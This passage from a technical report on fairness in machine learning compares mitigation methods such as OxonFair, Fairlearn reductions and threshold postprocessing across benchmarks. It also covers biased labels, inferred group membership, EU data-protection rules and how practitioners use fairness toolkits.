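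Kliachkin and colleagues tested the two algorithms on census records of 46,144 people in Virginia. The algorithms trained a network to predict who earned more than $50,000, while keeping the positive rate in each of five marital-status groups within 5 percentage points of the overall rate. Each run took one minute on a laptop. Both algorithms kept the measured rates within the bound, and SSL-ALM reduced the prediction loss faster. However, fairret calculated these rates by averaging scores, so the result does not show that the yes-or-no decisions also met the constraint.

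### OxonFair

*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is a postprocessing toolkit designed to work with deep networks. It sets a separate threshold for each group using held-out data, so the thresholds aren't distorted when a network has memorized its training labels. Users can specify any objective or constraint based on the counts of correct and incorrect decisions, such as maximizing accuracy while keeping every group's true positive rate at or above 70%. Fairlearn's `ThresholdOptimizer` offers far fewer constraints and needs each applicant's group at prediction time.

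For deep networks, OxonFair can build the thresholds into the network itself, in three steps:

1. The bank trains a network with two final layers, or heads, on top of shared hidden layers. One head, f, gives the repayment score. The other, g, estimates the applicant's group.
2. OxonFair searches held-out data for the best thresholds t in the rule "approve if f(x) − t · g(x) ≥ 0".
3. It merges the two heads into one. Since both are linear functions of the same hidden values, the merged head has the weights w_f − t · w_g and the bias b_f − t · b_g.

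Suppose the thresholds are +0.4 for group A and −0.4 for group B. An applicant has a repayment score of 0.2, where zero is the original cutoff, and g's estimates for the applicant are 0.9 for group A and 0.1 for group B. The adjusted score is 0.2 − (0.4 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1) = −0.12, so the bank refuses the loan. If the group estimates were reversed, the adjusted score would be 0.52 and the bank would approve the loan.

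The merged network has the same structure as an ordinary one and doesn't take the group as an input, but it still infers the group and adjusts the score accordingly. Delaney and colleagues call this a form of positive discrimination and caution that it may be legally or ethically inappropriate. So a lender can't assume that removing the group from the inputs removes the legal problem of separate cutoffs.

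The search takes much longer with each added group. On the Adult data, the slower search, which can use uncertain group estimates like those from g, took 1.2 seconds for two groups, 22 seconds for three and nearly seven minutes for four. Delaney and colleagues give no time for five. The toolkit is also known to find suboptimal solutions for equalized odds when it uses only one threshold per group, although Delaney and colleagues show how to add more.

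Delaney and colleagues compared OxonFair with Fairlearn and AIF360 only on tabular data. With decision trees, random forests and XGBoost models that fit their training data perfectly, Fairlearn's reduction left gaps in true positive rates of 7.5 to 11.8 points on test data, while OxonFair left gaps of 1.1 to 3.3 points. They also write that Fairlearn's postprocessing does not support validation data. But users can give `ThresholdOptimizer` held-out data by setting `prefit=True`, so this advantage of OxonFair is smaller than they suggest.

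### Results across data sets

On images, choosing thresholds on held-out data worked better than changing how the network trains. Delaney and colleagues trained networks to recognize 26 attributes in CelebA photos, such as glasses or blond hair, with sex as the sensitive feature. All the methods used the same type of network. The table lists accuracy, then the gap in true positive rates in percentage points.

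| Attributes | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Separate classifier for each sex | OxonFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 unrelated to gender | 93.1% / 16.5 | 92.7% / 19.6 | 92.6% / 7.8 | 92.8% / 3.2 |
| 6 related to gender | 86.7% / 26.4 | 86.1% / 25.0 | 85.6% / 6.5 | 85.8% / 3.9 |
| 6 with inconsistent labels | 83.0% / 21.9 | 82.5% / 29.1 | 82.3% / 17.2 | 82.1% / 2.4 |

OxonFair had the smallest gap on all three sets of attributes and lost less than one point of accuracy. It also did best when the requirement was a minimum for each group instead of equality between groups. When the true positive rate had to be at least 90% for both sexes, its average accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 77.6% for an ordinary network with a single lowered threshold.

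The adversarial method increased the gap on two of the three sets. It removes group information from the network's hidden values, so it is related to Zhang and colleagues' method but is not the same algorithm. But Buyl and colleagues also found that an adversarial method did worse than their penalties on tabular data, and Fairlearn's own examples were unstable. These results make adversarial training a poor first choice for the bank.

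OxonFair's advantage was less consistent on text. Delaney and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to detect hate speech on Twitter and toxic comments in the Jigsaw data set. They set a 5-point limit on the gap in true positive rates, measured on held-out data. As before, the table lists accuracy first, then the gap on test data.

| Method | Twitter, by gender | Jigsaw, by religion |
|---|---|---|
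| Ordinary training | 89.8% / 21.4 | 75.0% / 7.3 |
| Swapping gendered or religious words | 89.8% / 16.0 | 73.0% / 9.0 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 89.5% / 17.9 | 85.5% / 3.7 |
| True positive rate penalty | 89.1% / 13.2 | 82.2% / 4.6 |
| OxonFair, maximizing accuracy | 88.5% / 8.5 | 89.2% / 2.4 |
| OxonFair, maximizing F1 | 84.7% / 2.1 | 85.0% / 3.8 |

F1 combines precision and the true positive rate. On Twitter, OxonFair did much better than the penalties, although the version that maximized accuracy exceeded the 5-point limit on new data. On Jigsaw, the demographic parity penalty did about as well as the OxonFair version that maximized F1. The version that maximized accuracy had a smaller gap, but its F1 was 33.7, compared with 42.1 for ordinary training. Using people's recorded groups instead of inferred ones did not reliably help, so Delaney and colleagues attribute the weaker results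 mainly to the small number of positive examples.

The evidence for constraints over penalties is mostly about convenience. In their benchmark, Kliachkin and colleagues compared white people with everyone else in census records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma. They constrained the difference between the groups' average losses and repeated each run 10 times. The gaps below are twice their reported fairness measure, which averages each group's distance from the midpoint between the two.

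| Method | Gap in selection rates | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.6 points | 20.9% |
| fairret penalty | 18.2 points | 21.1% |
| Switching subgradient | 20.6 points | 21.2% |
| SSL-ALM | 16.6 points | 22.3% |
| Augmented Lagrangian without smoothing | 11.6 points | 24.4% |

The switching subgradient method kept the group losses closest together during training, but selection rates differed slightly more between groups than with ordinary training. A bank that wants equal selection rates therefore can't rely on equal losses to produce them.

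In a second test, on five marital-status groups in Virginia, a well-tuned penalty performed about as well as the constrained algorithms, although it eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on test data. The penalty's results depended heavily on λ, while SSL-ALM was less sensitive to its settings. Both tests used small networks and tabular data, so they do not show how constrained training performs on a large language model.

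The evidence is less encouraging for large networks in medical imaging. Delaney and colleagues cite a benchmark by Yongshuo Zong and coauthors in which leading methods that change training did not significantly improve on ordinary training. None of these comparisons applied a toolkit reduction to a deep image or language network, so the bank has no direct measurement of what it would gain from the extra training runs.

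## Comparing mitigation methods on the evidence

For tabular data, the bank can choose between a reduction, postprocessing and preprocessing. The first major comparison favored the reduction. A much larger one later favored postprocessing, at least when the bank has accurate scores and may use each applicant's group in its decisions. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set up their tests.

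### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested their reduction on four data sets, using a random 75% of each for training and the rest for testing.

| Data set | Records | What the model predicts | Sensitive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Gender, or gender and race together |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race |
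| Dutch census | 60,420 | Having a prestigious occupation | Gender |

"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" tested the reduction with logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees as base learners, at tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1. It compared the reduction with the postprocessing method of Hardt and colleagues for both demographic parity and equalized odds. For demographic parity, the comparison also included reweighting, which AIF360 calls Reweighing, and relabeling. Relabeling trains a model, changes the labels of people near its decision boundary until the disparity in the labels is gone, and retrains on the changed labels.

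The reduction matched or beat relabeling, reweighting and postprocessing, within statistical uncertainty. Relabeling often produced models that another method beat on both error and disparity. Reweighting traded accuracy for lower disparity efficiently, but it often left a substantial disparity. Postprocessing made the disparity statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with more errors than the reduction made at a similar disparity.

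Error rates varied much less than disparities did. Almost every method could remove a large part of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data, where errors rose the most in relative terms.

### Comparing methods at the same tolerance

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that earlier comparisons with postprocessing contained two errors. Researchers required postprocessing to achieve exact equality between groups but allowed other methods to leave a gap, and they applied the methods to underlying models of different quality.

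The bank example has both problems. The reduction's mixture of two models was 77.2% accurate, with a 2-point gap in selection rates. `ThresholdOptimizer`, applied to the original model's scores, was 75.5% accurate with no gap. If the bank allows the same 2-point gap here, it can approve 40% of group A and 38% of group B, and accuracy rises to 75.9%. The remaining 1.3-point difference arises because the second model in the mixture ranks group B's applicants better than the original model does. If that model also returned scores, the bank could postprocess those instead.

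To allow a gap under equalized odds, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program, which they published in a Python package called error-parity. It chooses a false positive rate and a true positive rate for each group, within what that group's ROC curve allows, to minimize the total error. For every pair of groups a and b, it requires

|FPRₐ − FPR_b| ≤ r and |TPRₐ − TPR_b| ≤ r

where r is the tolerance. In one of their examples, exact equality required random decisions for some groups, but a tolerance of 0.05 did not.

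Cruz and Hardt accounted for differences in the underlying models by "unprocessing" each one, which means taking a model trained under a fairness constraint and choosing the cutoffs for each group that give the highest accuracy, with no fairness requirement. Suppose a bank has model A, with 80% accuracy and a 20-point gap between groups, and model B, trained under a constraint, with 77% accuracy and a 5-point gap. A is more accurate, but B has the smaller gap. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy to only 79%, B's scores are slightly worse than A's, and Cruz and Hardt would expect A to do at least as well as B once the bank postprocesses A to a 5-point gap.

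They tested this prediction on each data set in four steps:

1. They trained 1,000 models on 60% of the data. These came from 20 combinations of learners and fairness methods, each with 50 random choices of hyperparameters.
2. They unprocessed every model on a 20% validation set and picked the most accurate one.
3. They postprocessed that single model on the validation set at many tolerances, in steps of 0.01.
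4. They compared the results with all 1,000 original models on the remaining 20%.

The learners were boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The fairness methods included Fairlearn's `ExponentiatedGradient`, `GridSearch` and `CorrelationRemover`, and AIF360's learning fair representations. Five of the data sets came from the American Community Survey (ACS), a US census survey, and had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. Cruz and Hardt tested on each of these twice, once with four racial groups and once with two. They also used a smaller medical survey, MEPS, and trained 11,000 models in total.

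On every data set, the most accurate model, once postprocessed, matched or beat all the other models at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. Among the other methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM, a version of boosted trees with built-in constraints, had the best tradeoffs. The two preprocessing methods did poorly.

Postprocessing was also much faster. Solving the linear program usually took a few seconds, while exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long as training the ordinary boosted trees. On some data sets, the reductions took up to a hundred times as long.

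On three of the five ACS data sets, the most accurate model came from boosted trees with a mitigation method rather than from ordinary training. The method was `CorrelationRemover` on two of them and `GridSearch` on the third. With 1,000 candidates, chance may have determined which of the nearly equally accurate models ranked first. Still, a bank that has already run a reduction can include the resulting models among its candidates for postprocessing.

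### How far the result extends

The result does not contradict the theory showing that postprocessing can fail badly. Hardt and colleagues' guarantee applies when scores are close to the true probabilities, and the known counterexamples rely on models whose scores are far from them. Cruz and Hardt suggest that boosted trees produce scores close to the true probabilities on large tabular data sets. They expect scores to be less accurate on smaller data sets such as MEPS, where the confidence intervals in their experiments were wide.

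The choice of learner may also explain part of the disagreement with the 2018 experiments. In every ACS experiment with four groups, the winning model used boosted trees. No model based on logistic regression reached the region of high accuracy and low disparity that Cruz and Hardt focused on. A bank that must use logistic regression, perhaps because a regulator wants a simple formula, therefore has less reason to assume that postprocessing will be best and should try a reduction as well.

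Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds, so their results may not apply to demographic parity. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) include the study among comparisons that often rely on a narrow set of data sets. Five of the six data sets Cruz and Hardt used come from a single survey.

In contrast, the later *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports 83.3% accuracy on the Adult data for a model trained with a fairness penalty and 80.3% for equalized odds postprocessing. The remaining fairness gaps were almost the same, at 2.3 and 2.1 points. But the comparison did not unprocess the models, so the difference in accuracy could come from better scores rather than a better way of enforcing fairness.

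### Newer tests of the toolkits' methods

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compared eight AIF360 methods on four data sets, with three learners and 20 random seeds. It focused mainly on models trained on artificial records, generated with enough noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Reweighing, reject option classification and equalized odds postprocessing were the most reliable methods, and the two postprocessing methods usually had the best tradeoffs. Exponentiated gradient kept accuracy close to that of an unmitigated model but reduced disparities less.

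That ranking may overstate postprocessing's advantage. In the main tests, the researchers tuned the postprocessors on held-out real records but gave the other methods only the artificial ones. The advantage could be smaller for a bank that trains on its real records.

Reweighing reduced gaps in selection rates more than gaps in true positive rates. Learning fair representations produced the smallest disparities among the preprocessing methods, but it reduced accuracy substantially and sometimes failed on COMPAS because the transformed data contained only one outcome.

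Exponentiated gradient also tended to have better tradeoffs than the new preprocessing method introduced in *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026). The researchers who designed the method expected this, because a reduction works directly on the decision rule. They recommend preprocessing for organizations that release data to others, since the recipients can then train any model on it.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested only `ThresholdOptimizer`, but did so in eight evaluations on topics such as lending, health and education. When the original gap in selection rates was above 20 points, the method reduced it for 9 of 14 models. When the gap was below 5 points, the method increased it for 3 of 4 models, by between 0.1 and 2.2 points. These increases are small, so they are a reason to check the result but don't prove serious harm.

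All five failures at large gaps came from problems with measurement or setup. Four involved groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. The COMPAS test set, for example, had only one Native American defendant and seven Asian defendants, and these two groups determined the reported gaps. When they were excluded, mitigation reduced the gap for logistic regression from 38.5 to 18.7 points, whereas the original calculation had shown an increase.

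The fifth failure occurred with a random forest that predicted students' grades. The forest had memorized its training data, and the method chose cutoffs on that same data. A random forest trained on MEPS had the same problem. The table shows the gaps in selection rates on test data.

| Random forest | Before mitigation | Cutoffs from training data | Cutoffs from held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
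| Student grades | 23.5 points | 36.3 points | 0.7 points |
| MEPS | About 9 points | 25.3 points | 3.7 points |

Logistic regression and boosted trees do not memorize the training data as completely, and in these two evaluations their gaps shrank less with cutoffs chosen on held-out data than with cutoffs chosen on the training data.

The study also shows why a bank should look at more than the gap between groups. On loans from Lending Club, an online lender, boosted trees predicted default for less than 4% of borrowers before `ThresholdOptimizer` was applied. Afterwards they predicted it for about 40% in every income group, twice the actual default rate. The study had set `ThresholdOptimizer` to maximize balanced accuracy, which weights defaulters and reliable borrowers equally, so this change may come from the objective as much as from the fairness constraint.

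The least encouraging results come from medicine. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested methods from all three stages, including exponentiated gradient and reweighting, on models that predict strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It compared groups defined by race and gender together. Only 22.3% of the runs with a single method reduced the equalized odds gap, and on average the gap grew by 7.2 points.

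They deliberately made the test hard by training on patients from some US states and testing on later patients from others, where strokes were twice as common. The groups were also small. The test set had 679 Black patients, about 100 of whom would have had a stroke at the overall rate. Splitting those 100 by gender leaves about 50 people for estimating each true positive rate, with a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. The study is therefore better evidence that fairness gains can disappear in new places than it is against any one method.

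Combining methods did not reliably help. In the stroke data, 26.2% of combinations reduced the gap, and the average increase was 16.3 points. On artificial data built to match each method's purpose, combinations reduced the gap by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.8 for single methods. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* also found that adding postprocessing to a model trained for fairness often brought no further improvement.

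No family of methods avoids the basic tradeoffs. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods on tabular data and found that gains for one group came with losses for another. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), methods from Fairlearn and AIF360 that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another.

### Why rankings change between studies

Simson and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether one method is consistently best. They applied seven methods and an unmitigated logistic regression to 136 combinations of data set and sensitive feature, with five random splits each, producing 5,440 models. Learning fair representations, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably and no method was consistently best. Many runs changed accuracy or fairness by no more than one point.

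Random splits account for some of this variation. In the 2018 experiments, the COMPAS test set was a quarter of the data, or about 1,980 people. With an error rate of around one third, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, which is enough to hide a modest difference between methods. A bank should repeat its comparison over several splits and report the spread.

**Data preparation** also differs between studies and can change the results. Agarwal and colleagues used 7,918 COMPAS records, Angelozzi and Arcolezi used 5,050, and the eight-domain test of `ThresholdOptimizer` used 6,172. That test also ran the same law school data through two pipelines, one of which removed race from the model's inputs. With boosted trees, the gap after mitigation was 3.0 points in one pipeline and 1.4 in the other.

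**The base learner** can matter more than the mitigation method. These are some of the unmitigated models from the stroke study:

| Model | AUC | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.826 | 36.0 points |
| XGBoost | 0.824 | 50.0 points |
| Random forest | 0.824 | 6.3 points |
| Logistic regression | 0.773 | 32.9 points |
| Decision tree | 0.653 | 100 points |

The first three models rank patients almost equally well, yet their gaps differ by up to 44 points. Some of this is noise from the small groups, and some probably comes from where each model's scores fall around the cutoff. Trying several learners before any mitigation takes little effort and may solve part of the problem.

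**Access to the sensitive feature** determines whether a published ranking applies to the bank. Agarwal and colleagues included the feature among the inputs to give the reduction the same information as postprocessing, so their results do not show how much accuracy a reduction loses without it. A lender that may not use group membership in its decisions cannot use the method that performed best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison.

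**The performance measure** can also reverse a ranking of methods. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared a new model with exponentiated gradient on Alabama income data. With age as the sensitive feature, exponentiated gradient had the better tradeoff between accuracy and equalized odds. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced accuracy with AUC, because its mixture of yes-or-no models does not produce good scores for ranking people.

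*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of 10 methods on six tabular data sets, addresses this problem by letting users set the output type, fairness definition and sensitive features before they compare methods.

### Adult, COMPAS and their replacements

Many of the published results are based on a few old data sets. Simson and colleagues list contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes among the known flaws of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit.

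Predicting a low income for everyone in the Adult dataset is already 76% accurate, which leaves little room for methods to differ in accuracy. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used newer income data from Utah and set the cutoff at the median, $38,000, so that a constant prediction would be right only half the time.

Cruz and Hardt chose not to use COMPAS because other researchers had found measurement bias and label leakage (some inputs reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict). They also avoided German Credit because it has only 1,000 records, dates from 1973 to 1975, and is coded in a way that makes it impossible to recover a person's sex.

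In 2021, Frances Ding and coauthors published replacements for Adult in a Python package called folktables. Its five main tasks use ACS records to predict income, employment, commuting time, public health insurance coverage and whether someone has moved. The data sets are large enough to measure small differences between methods, but none of the tasks is a real decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan. When Cruz and Hardt compared only Black and white people, the unmitigated gap for moving and employment was below one point, too small to test whether a method worked.

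Simson and colleagues published FairGround in 2025. It contains 44 tabular data sets, ranging from 118 to 3.2 million records each, and a Python package that prepares and splits them in a standard way. Nearly 60% of the data sets come from the United States.

Testing a method on all 136 combinations takes a lot of computing, so the package also has smaller collections of 5 and 22. Simson and colleagues chose these so that methods would behave as differently as possible from one data set to the next. They also looked for properties of a data set that predict how well a method will work. The most consistently important one was how easily a model could predict the sensitive feature from the other columns. A bank can measure this on its own data before it chooses a method.

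### Matching a method to the situation

The toolkits' documentation often leaves out what a user needs to make this choice. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the documentation of 20 methods in five toolkits. For 11 of AIF360's 13 methods, they found no clear statement of whether the method handles anything other than a binary sensitive feature. They propose a standard information sheet with sections on metadata, how the method works, where it fits in the pipeline, which kind of fairness it enforces, its technical constraints, and the data it has been tested on. They have published 24 sheets in a searchable online catalog.

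A bank can use the sheets to rule out methods that do not fit, then compare the rest on its own records at the same tolerance, with the table as a starting point.

| Situation | Method to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has accurate scores, wants equalized odds and may use the group in decisions | Postprocess the most accurate model, with a tolerance | It matched or beat every alternative in Cruz and Hardt's tests |
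| The bank may not use the group in decisions | A reduction, with the group left out of the inputs | Among the methods Agarwal and colleagues tested, only postprocessing needed the group at prediction time |
| The bank has to keep a simple model | Both a reduction and postprocessing | Postprocessing sometimes made more errors in Agarwal and colleagues' tests |
| The model fits its training data almost perfectly | Postprocessing with held-out data | Held-out cutoffs reversed two failures in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* |
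| The bank can afford only one training run and may not use the group in decisions | Reweighing | Angelozzi and Arcolezi found steady reductions in selection rate gaps, but smaller ones in true positive rate gaps |
| An organization releases data for others to model | Preprocessing | It works with any later model, though *Task-tailored Pre-processing* found worse tradeoffs than with a reduction |
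| The bank needs scores to rank applicants | A method other than exponentiated gradient | The reduction's AUC dropped sharply in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* |
| The gap is already below 5 points | No mitigation, unless a test on held-out data shows a benefit | `ThresholdOptimizer` widened 3 of 4 such gaps in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* |
| One method has not closed the gap | A different learner before a second method | Most combinations widened the gap in the stroke study by Souligne and colleagues, while gaps varied widely between learners |

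## Deciding whether toolkit mitigation suits the problem

A mitigation method helps only if it is applied to the right problem. Using Fairlearn or AIF360 assumes that the user knows each person's group, that the label measures what matters, that the harm appears in a rate the software can compute, and that a model should make the decision at all. The software can't test these assumptions, so an organization has to examine them before it runs any algorithm.

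### When the label is wrong

In Fairlearn's example, a company trains a hiring model on past job evaluations. Suppose it has evaluated 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group are good at the job. Managers rate all 50 capable men well but mark down 20 of the 50 capable women. The company then trains the model to predict these ratings under an equalized odds constraint.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
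| Rated well | 50 | 30 |
| Of these, the model recommends | 40 | 24 |
| Rated poorly | 50 | 70 |
| Of these, the model recommends | 10 | 14 |
| True positive rate, by rating | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate, by rating | 20% | 20% |
| Share of capable people recommended | 80% | 56% |

Both toolkits would report that the model satisfies equalized odds exactly. But if the model treats the 20 underrated women like everyone else with a poor rating, it recommends only four of them. It also recommends 24 capable women who were rated well, for a total of 28 of the 50 capable women, compared with 40 of the 50 capable men.

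Demographic parity would reduce the harm but not remove it, because biased ratings would still influence which women the model recommends. To recommend 50 women instead of 38, the model might choose 27 of the 30 women rated well and 23 of the 70 rated poorly. About seven of those 23 would be underrated women, so the model would recommend 67% of capable women.

The same company may have other problems with its data. If it has hired few women, the model may be less accurate for them, and more data on women could help. If the features that predict success for men don't predict it for women, more records with the same features may not help, and the company may need different features. Neither remedy would correct the managers' ratings.

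The same failure occurred in US healthcare. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used risk score that predicted healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need. Spending was lower for groups with less access to care, so the score steered Black patients away from programs that offered extra help. Checking the score against recorded spending would not have revealed the problem, because it was calibrated within each group.

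Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend comparing predictions with an independent measure of need. The company could similarly ask trained assessors to judge work samples without knowing who produced them. If women received lower ratings than men for equally good work, the company should correct its evaluations before it trains a model. The independent measure may also be flawed, and Bellibatlu and colleagues use the comparison as a diagnostic, not a pass-or-fail test.

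### Harms that no rate measures

Even with a perfect label, equal rates can leave other harms in place. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) lists several from earlier research. A selection rate counts every rejection equally, although losing a job offer harms some people far more than others. The data may also invade people's privacy or sort them into offensive categories. If the company trained its model on applicants' private messages, equalizing the selection rates would not undo the intrusion.

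Some people object to using a model at all, for example because they believe a person deserves an individual judgment rather than a comparison with people who came before. The company should also compare the model with alternatives such as structured interviews or better training for managers. This comparison can favor the model. If managers currently select men and women at rates 20 points apart, a model with a 5-point gap may be an improvement, provided the label is sound.

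Fairlearn's developers note that data collection or monitoring may be a better place to intervene than training. They also warn that the people who use a model may change their habits once it is running. For example, recruiters might stop reading the applications of anyone the model ranks low, even if the company introduced the rankings only as advice.

### Missing and inferred groups

If nobody has recorded the sensitive feature, the bank from the earlier examples can't measure its 26-point gap in selection rates or train a reduction to close it. The simplest solution is to ask applicants, explain why, and keep the answers away from the people who decide on loans. But some applicants won't answer, and leaving them out can distort the result. Suppose everyone in group A answers, but in group B all 30 approved applicants answer and only half of the 70 refused ones do. Group B's selection rate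 among those who answered is 30 ÷ 65, or 46%, so the gap appears to be 10 points.

Organizations sometimes infer the group instead, for example from surnames or addresses. If the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions within each true group, then

measured gap = true gap × (p + q − 1)

where p is the share of people labeled A who really belong to A, and q is the same share for B. If both are 80%, the bank's gap of 26 points appears as 15.6. A model that meets a 5-point limit between the inferred groups could then have a true gap of 8.3 points.

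The mistakes are often related to the decisions, because an address that suggests a person's group may also reflect their wealth. Suppose the bank labels everyone by the majority group in their neighborhood:

| | Approved in mostly-A neighborhoods | Approved in mostly-B neighborhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
| Group B | 18 of 30 | 12 of 70 |
| Everyone, as labeled | 68 of 110 (62%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |

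The measured gap is 42 points, but the true gap is still 26. The formula would have predicted a measured gap of about 13 points, so the bank can't tell from the number of labeling errors alone whether it is overstating or understating the disparity.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jiahao Chen and coauthors, 2019) used location as a proxy for race in US mortgage applications. Assigning people to a racial group when their estimated probability of belonging to it passed a threshold generally overstated the disparity between groups, by an amount that depended strongly on the threshold. Weighting each person by the probabilities instead tended to understate it.

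The bank can reduce this uncertainty by asking a random sample of applicants to report their group and checking how errors in the inferred groups relate to its decisions. Inferred groups are more defensible for estimating an overall gap than for treating individuals differently. With `ThresholdOptimizer`, a wrong guess would give an applicant the wrong group's cutoff.

### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other traits unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but people who need a job or a loan may not feel free to refuse. Sex and age are not on the list, so the company could analyze its evaluations by sex under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Inferring ethnicity from surnames does not avoid the prohibition, because the EU's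 Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that it also covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly.

The AI Act of 2024 added an exception for correcting bias. Article 10(5) of the original text lets providers of high-risk AI systems process these sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those used to screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The provider must meet several conditions:

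- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- The provider limits reuse of the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonyms, and controls who has access.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed the data.

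The EU has since amended the Act, and the amended text has been in force since July 2026. The European Commission's draft extended the permission to organizations that use AI systems built by others, and to systems that are not high-risk. An organization should check the amended text before relying on the 2024 conditions.

The original conditions seem to suit a reduction better than `ThresholdOptimizer`, which needs to know every new applicant's group and so is hard to reconcile with deleting the data. Deletion also makes later monitoring harder, because the bank would need new group data for each check. Permission to process the data doesn't mean the bank may use different cutoffs for different groups, because that depends on discrimination law.

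### How people use the toolkits

In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (2021), Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six toolkits with what practitioners needed. They ran a focus group, interviewed people with experience of fairness problems, and surveyed a wider group. Practitioners found the toolkits hard to learn and to fit into their existing systems, and got little guidance on choosing a metric. They found some output too detailed and some too simple for complex results. They also needed help explaining the results to colleagues without technical training. Lee and Singh warned that a badly designed toolkit could create false confidence in a flawed model.

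In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022), eleven practitioners thought aloud while they used Fairlearn and AIF360, and 56 people answered a follow-up survey. Some participants dropped the sensitive features from the data, copied example code, or changed the problem to fit the toolkit. For example, a bank might change its problem by turning a choice between approval, refusal and human review into a yes-or-no decision so that it could use a parity constraint. Copying example code is also risky, because Fairlearn's basic adversarial example produces a model with a very large gap between groups.

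Balayn and colleagues tested whether learning about a toolkit changes how people work. In 2022 they interviewed 30 practitioners. Eleven had used Fairlearn, nine had used AIF360, and ten had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness. All 30 described how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. The ten newcomers then took a tutorial on one of the toolkits and worked on a second task, predicting people's use of medical services.

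Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not consider fairness on their own. Afterwards, they discussed unfair outputs, ways to reduce them, and tradeoffs with accuracy. The toolkits had no visible effect on whether participants considered harms beyond unequal outcomes. The study had no group that repeated the exercise without a tutorial, so some of the improvement may have come from the interviewers' questions. One participant credited the discussion more than the toolkit for changing their perspective.

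Newer research has looked more at why people adopt the toolkits. *From Expectation to Habit* (2024) surveyed software practitioners and found that the main drivers were habit and the expectation that a toolkit would be useful. People can adopt a toolkit for either reason without using it well. Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Bita*, report that adoption of fairness testing tools remains limited and cite evaluations that found broken dependencies, thin documentation and tools that assumed expert knowledge. They built a chatbot to help software testers look for bias and plan tests. They demonstrated it on a sign language translator and a cosmetics device, but did not measure whether it changed testers' behavior.

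### Do toolkits encourage box-ticking?

Balayn and colleagues' interviews provide the strongest evidence for the box-ticking charge. Six of the ten newcomers took the toolkits at face value, as did four of the nine participants with more experience and two of the 11 most experienced. They computed every available metric without considering what it meant, or declared a model satisfactory once arbitrarily chosen metrics reached certain values. One participant said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox".

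Others have criticized toolkits more generally. In *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits*, Hollanek argues that most AI ethics toolkits rest on a reductionist view of ethics. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues point out that resources designed for every situation can be too general to use in a particular one. Madaio is also one of Fairlearn's maintainers.

In Fairlearn's documentation, Weerts and colleagues tried to prevent box-ticking by placing explanations of social context alongside the code instead of in a separate document. The user guide covers construct validity (whether a label measures what it is supposed to measure) and the risk of stripping a problem of its social context. The example notebooks are meant to describe realistic uses and harm to real people. Fairlearn also has no tool that automatically chooses a mitigation method.

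Little evidence suggests that this guidance changes behavior. Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference in how Fairlearn and AIF360 users thought about harms, even though Fairlearn offers more such guidance. They also observed that practitioners did not always heed Fairlearn's warnings. But the study had only 16 people using one toolkit and 14 using the other, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also did not test the guidance directly by assigning some people to read it and others to skip it.

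Discussing fairness with others looks more promising than reading documentation. All ten participants who had worked with researchers or interdisciplinary teams on fairness chose metrics according to the situation. Among those who had learned about the metrics mainly through code, half looked at every metric without reflecting on what it meant. People who seek out such discussions may already be more critical, so this doesn't prove that the discussions caused the difference. Still, the company could ask someone outside the modeling team to question the label and the choice of metric before anyone runs a reduction.

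That person would also need the authority to stop a project, which neither better documentation nor a better algorithm can provide. Several participants said that they could point out harms but that whoever had requested the model made the final decision about deployment.

### Whether anyone maintains the software

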